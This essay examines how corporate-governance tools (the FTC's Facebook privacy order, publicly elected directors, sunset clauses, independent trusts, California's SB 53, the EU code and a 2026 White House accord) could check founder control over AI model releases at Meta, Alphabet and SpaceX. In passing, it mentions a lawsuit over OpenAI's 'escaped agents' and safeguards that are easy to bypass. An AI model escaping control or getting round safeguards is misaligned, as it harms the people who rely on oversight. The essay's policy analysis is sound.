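The order also gave Facebook 180 days to add a rule to its charter. Removing a privacy committee member for good-faith actions in that role now takes two-thirds of all shareholder votes, even if someone gives another reason as a pretext. The rule had to be in the charter because a Delaware judge held in 2017, in a case about Nutrisystem, that bylaws can't require a two-thirds vote to remove directors.

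Simons, Phillips and Wilson (2019), the three commissioners who voted for the settlement, pointed out in their statement, *In re Facebook, Inc*, that Mark Zuckerberg controls less than two-thirds of the votes. On the April 2026 share counts, he would need about 328 million votes from other shareholders to reach that threshold, or 15% of the votes they hold.

Zuckerberg must also certify to the FTC every quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order, and a false certification could bring him civil and criminal penalties. He would bear a personal penalty in full, whereas his 13.5% stake would leave him bearing about $675 million of another $5 billion fine on Meta. But the order lets him rely on his staff's certifications and on summaries of their reports, so he would probably not be penalised if they misled him.

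### How a founder could get around the order

The two-thirds rule covers removal, but all of Meta's directors face election every year. Zuckerberg's votes decide those elections, and the rule doesn't require him to re-elect members of the privacy committee. The nominating committee controls whom the board nominates, but the order doesn't stop a shareholder from proposing candidates directly if the bylaws allow it.

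The nominating committee is also less protected. The two-thirds rule covers only members of the privacy committee, so Zuckerberg's votes alone could remove three of the nominating committee's four members. The fourth, Peggy Alford, sits on both committees. Unless she steps aside, she chairs the nominating committee when it decides whether members of the privacy committee, including her, are independent.

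Meta's privacy committee has become less focused on privacy over time. In a fact sheet, the FTC promised a committee whose sole focus would be privacy, but the order let Facebook give the job to an existing committee. Since 2025 the privacy committee has also been Meta's audit committee, which has many other duties. The fact sheet describes a power to remove the officers responsible for privacy compliance, but the part of the order that defines the committee's job gives it no vote on products.

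Outsiders know little about what the committee has done with these powers. Facebook's *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (2020) described the committee as part of a fundamental change in the company. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had not fully complied with the order, citing gaps that the outside assessor had found in the privacy programme. Meta called the move a political stunt and later sued. The assessor's findings reached the regulator, as the order intended, but there is no public account of what the committee did about the gaps.

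Two FTC commissioners voted against the Facebook settlement, partly because it left Zuckerberg in control of the board. The majority replied that no court would have taken away his votes or his job. The FTC could not have claimed that Facebook's board structure was illegal, so a judge would probably not have ordered any change to it. The order left most of the board exposed to Zuckerberg's voting power, but the FTC got more by negotiating than it could have won at trial.

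A similar order on AI safety would need a company that had broken the law and preferred to settle. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over its escaped agents and investigated xAI over Grok's images, so a state could seek such an order. Copying the Facebook terms would work badly at SpaceX because Elon Musk's 82.3% of the votes already exceeds two-thirds. The threshold would have to be about 85% to make him depend on other shareholders as much as Zuckerberg does. At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin would need about 29% of the other shareholders' votes to reach two-thirds, even if they voted together.

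### Directors whom outside shareholders elect

A charter can avoid these thresholds by letting the class of shares held by the public elect some directors. At the *New York Times*, public shareholders elect 30% of the board and the controlling family elects the rest. At a Delaware company, a founder who holds few shares of the class that elects such directors can't remove them without cause.

If Meta's Class A shareholders elected three of its twelve directors, the nine Zuckerberg chose could still outvote them on every release. But the three could ask awkward questions, demand test results and threaten to resign without worrying that he would vote them out.

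Delaware law lets a charter give some directors more votes than others and require a larger majority for certain decisions. A charter could therefore bar the company from releasing a model above a set danger level unless most of the publicly elected directors agreed. If the charter made this a special right of the public's shares, the founder couldn't repeal it alone, because those shareholders would get a separate vote on the change. This comes closer to a real veto than any other remedy within ordinary company law.

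Britain's version is weaker. Under listing rules introduced in 2014, independent directors at a company with a controlling shareholder need approval both from all shareholders and from the shareholders other than the controller. But if the other shareholders refuse, the company can hold a second vote after 90 days in which the controller's votes count. The controller can therefore still elect the director, but only after a delay and by publicly overruling the other shareholders.

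Directors elected by outside shareholders would be independent of the founder but not necessarily careful about safety. Outside shareholders gave little support to the AI proposals at Meta and Alphabet in 2026, and investors who want faster growth could elect directors who favor quicker releases.

### Ending the extra votes

A sunset clause ends the founder's voting control, but only when its date arrives. The software company Twilio listed in 2016 with a seven-year limit on its ten-vote shares, which lost their extra votes in June 2023. Activist investors soon pressed the company to sell businesses, and Jeff Lawson, its co-founder and chief executive, stepped down in January 2024.

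Twilio's investors wanted better returns, and safety was not in dispute. A board freed from its founder's control this way answers to investors instead, and they may dislike an expensive delay as much as the founder does.

Giving every share one vote would also affect the three companies differently. Zuckerberg would have about 13.5% of the votes at Meta, and Page and Brin about 11% at Alphabet. Musk would have about 46% at SpaceX, counting shares he has yet to earn. He could no longer dismiss directors on his own by written consent, but he would still outvote everyone else at any meeting where fewer than about 85% of the other shares voted.

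None of the three companies has a clause with a date, and the founders have the votes to defeat one.

### Reporting outside votes separately

Most of Meta's outside shareholders seem to want voting results by share class. Publishing them would be cheap and would take no power from the founder. It would show exactly how many outside shareholders opposed a director or a policy, which people now have to estimate by subtraction.

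Estimates of the Class A vote are good enough when the result is lopsided but poor when it is close. Most Class A votes seem to have gone against John Elkann at Meta's 2026 meeting, but that depends on how Class B shareholders voted. An official count showing that most Class A votes opposed him would be harder for the board to dismiss.

Reporting outside shareholders' votes separately would help more if the results had consequences. A company could promise, for example, that directors who lose the vote among outside shareholders will leave the committee that oversees AI. Without such a promise, the figures only add to a founder's bad publicity, and Zuckerberg and Musk have both tolerated a lot of it.

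### Letting an outside body choose directors

Anthropic gives the power to choose most of its directors to a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust that controls its board* that Stubbs joined recently. Kahn expects the company's planned stock-market listing to put increasing pressure on the arrangement.

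Anthropic has said that a large enough majority of its shareholders can change its trust arrangement without the trustees' agreement. This weakness would matter much more at a founder-controlled company. Many separate investors would have to act together to reach that majority at Anthropic, while Musk might reach it alone at SpaceX. A trust there would need terms that the founder's votes could not change.

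No shareholder can vote out OpenAI's Foundation, which appoints the directors of the business, but the two boards consist of nearly the same people.

Meta already has an outside body, although it doesn't choose directors. The Oversight Board, which Zuckerberg proposed in 2018, decides whether particular posts stay on Meta's platforms, and Meta has promised to obey those rulings. Meta funds it through a separate trust, so Zuckerberg can't simply dismiss its members. But its advice on general policy isn't binding. When Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in January 2025, the Oversight Board criticised the company for acting hastily but couldn't reverse the decision.

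In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) draws on her experience as a member of the Oversight Board to assess what independent oversight of AI would require. The title refers to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him up before he heard the Sirens. A founder could similarly give an outside body the final word on the most dangerous releases, ideally before having a particular model to defend. The body would need its own funding and a contract that someone other than the company could enforce. As far as outsiders know, DeepMind's ethics board had neither.

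### What California, Illinois and the EU change

No public rule on advanced AI takes votes away from a founder. These rules mostly affect what directors know and what the company must disclose.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe the internal governance practices that ensure staff follow it. It doesn't require the board to have a role. The brief governance passages that xAI and Google have published may be enough to comply.

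Another part of SB 53 is more useful to directors. Large developers must give staff who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report them, and must share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If staff accuse an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share the report with that person. The requirement fills part of the gap in Meta's own reporting procedure, but with only quarterly sharing required, directors might not see a report until after the model has been released.

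SB 53 also requires a developer to follow its own framework. If Meta's framework included a reversal right for the board and managers released a model that the board had blocked, California could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for Meta. Zuckerberg could still replace the directors first, and Meta could delete the clause if it published the change and its reasons within 30 days. Because companies can be penalized for breaking their own frameworks, they have a reason to promise as little as possible in them.

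Illinois has added an audit requirement. An audit can reveal that a company ignored its own rules, and a founder would struggle to hide that from directors who see the report. Audits work less well when the rules are as vague as xAI's.

Under the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, developers should assign responsibility for overseeing the risks, owning them, monitoring them and checking that the process works. Oversight can go to a board committee or another independent body. The executive who monitors the risks shouldn't also run research or product development, which would rule out the Chief AI Officer's double role at Meta.

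Google signed the whole code in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU's AI Act. Meta must still comply with the Act but can show compliance in another way. At Google and xAI, the code could put a board committee in charge of AI risk. The code doesn't specify who elects the committee, so a director whom Musk can dismiss at any time could serve on it.

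### The White House accord

The terms of the voluntary accord that Meta, Google and xAI signed in September 2026 are closer to those of the Facebook order. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its text. Each company agrees to monitor its models, set up an internal team that checks the monitoring, and bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. It also agrees to name an independent board committee to receive reports from all of these and "ensure any issues identified are remediated".

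That last duty is stronger than a right to read reports. If an auditor found that a model's safeguards against weapons research were easy to bypass, the committee could argue that the company had to fix them before release. But the accord doesn't give the committee a vote on the release. It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and sets no common auditor or testing method, according to Kumari's *US AI accord*.

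| | FTC order on Facebook | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the outside assessor | Facebook, with the approval of the committee and the FTC | The company |
| Who receives the findings | The committee and the FTC | The committee |
| Can the founder dismiss committee members? | Only with two-thirds of the votes, if the reason is their privacy work | Yes, if he has the votes |
| Does the chief executive certify compliance? | Yes, every quarter | No |
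| Who can enforce it | The FTC | Nobody |

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials met the companies on 3 December to discuss how to carry it out. Besides the deadlines for the auditor and the board committee, the companies agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The article does not name an auditor or committee at any of the companies.

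Meta and Alphabet already have independent committees that could take on the job, but SpaceX has fewer people to choose from. Donald Harrison, the Google executive on its board, resigned on 4 November, and SpaceX said he had no disagreement with the company, according to Business Standard's *SpaceX director Donald Harrison resigns from board a day after US election*. That leaves five directors whom SpaceX counts as independent: Ira Ehrenpreis, Randy Glein, Steve Jurvetson, Luke Nosek and Roelof Botha, a venture capitalist who was once PayPal's finance chief.

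Some of the five also sit on a special committee that is considering a possible merger with Tesla. Musk hasn't named the committee's members. The directors who are supposed to check his AI models may therefore also be negotiating one of his largest deals. They have a heavy workload, and he can replace any of them.

### Why would a founder agree?

The most serious objection to these remedies is that the founder has to accept them. A founder who wouldn't respect a strong committee can refuse to create it, so the remedies would mostly be adopted by founders who hardly need them.

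The objection is too strong, because founders sometimes need something from other people. Facebook needed to end an FTC investigation, and in 2026 Zuckerberg needed Meta's directors to support a new class of shares. The directors could have asked for protected seats on a safety committee in return.

SpaceX's talks with Tesla may offer another opportunity. Musk doesn't hold a majority of the votes at Tesla, so its other shareholders could make a merger conditional on directors he can't remove. They would have to care enough about AI safety to use their bargaining power for that rather than for a better price.

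Legislators don't need a founder's consent, but they have mostly left voting rights alone. In 1988 the SEC adopted a rule to stop listed companies from reducing existing shareholders' voting rights, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 1990 because Congress hadn't given the agency that power. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made independent audit committees responsible for hiring and overseeing a listed company's auditor, even where one shareholder controls the votes. A similar law could give a safety committee power over releases, but it would also have to protect the committee's members from dismissal, which the 2002 law doesn't do.

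Directors whom nobody can remove might also block useful models out of excessive caution, or approve dangerous ones because they don't understand them. The Facebook order addressed part of this problem by requiring some knowledge of privacy. A safety committee would need members who can understand a biosecurity evaluation, and fixed terms would let somebody replace members who do the job badly.

A founder with several companies could also avoid a board's check by moving the work to another of them. The Facebook order binds the company's successors and any business it controls, but not a separate company that Zuckerberg might own himself. Musk has already made a similar threat at Tesla. If SpaceX's directors gained a real veto, he could develop the next model elsewhere if he could take the staff and computers with him. SpaceX's board could refuse to sell him the computers, but it couldn't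 stop engineers from resigning to join him.
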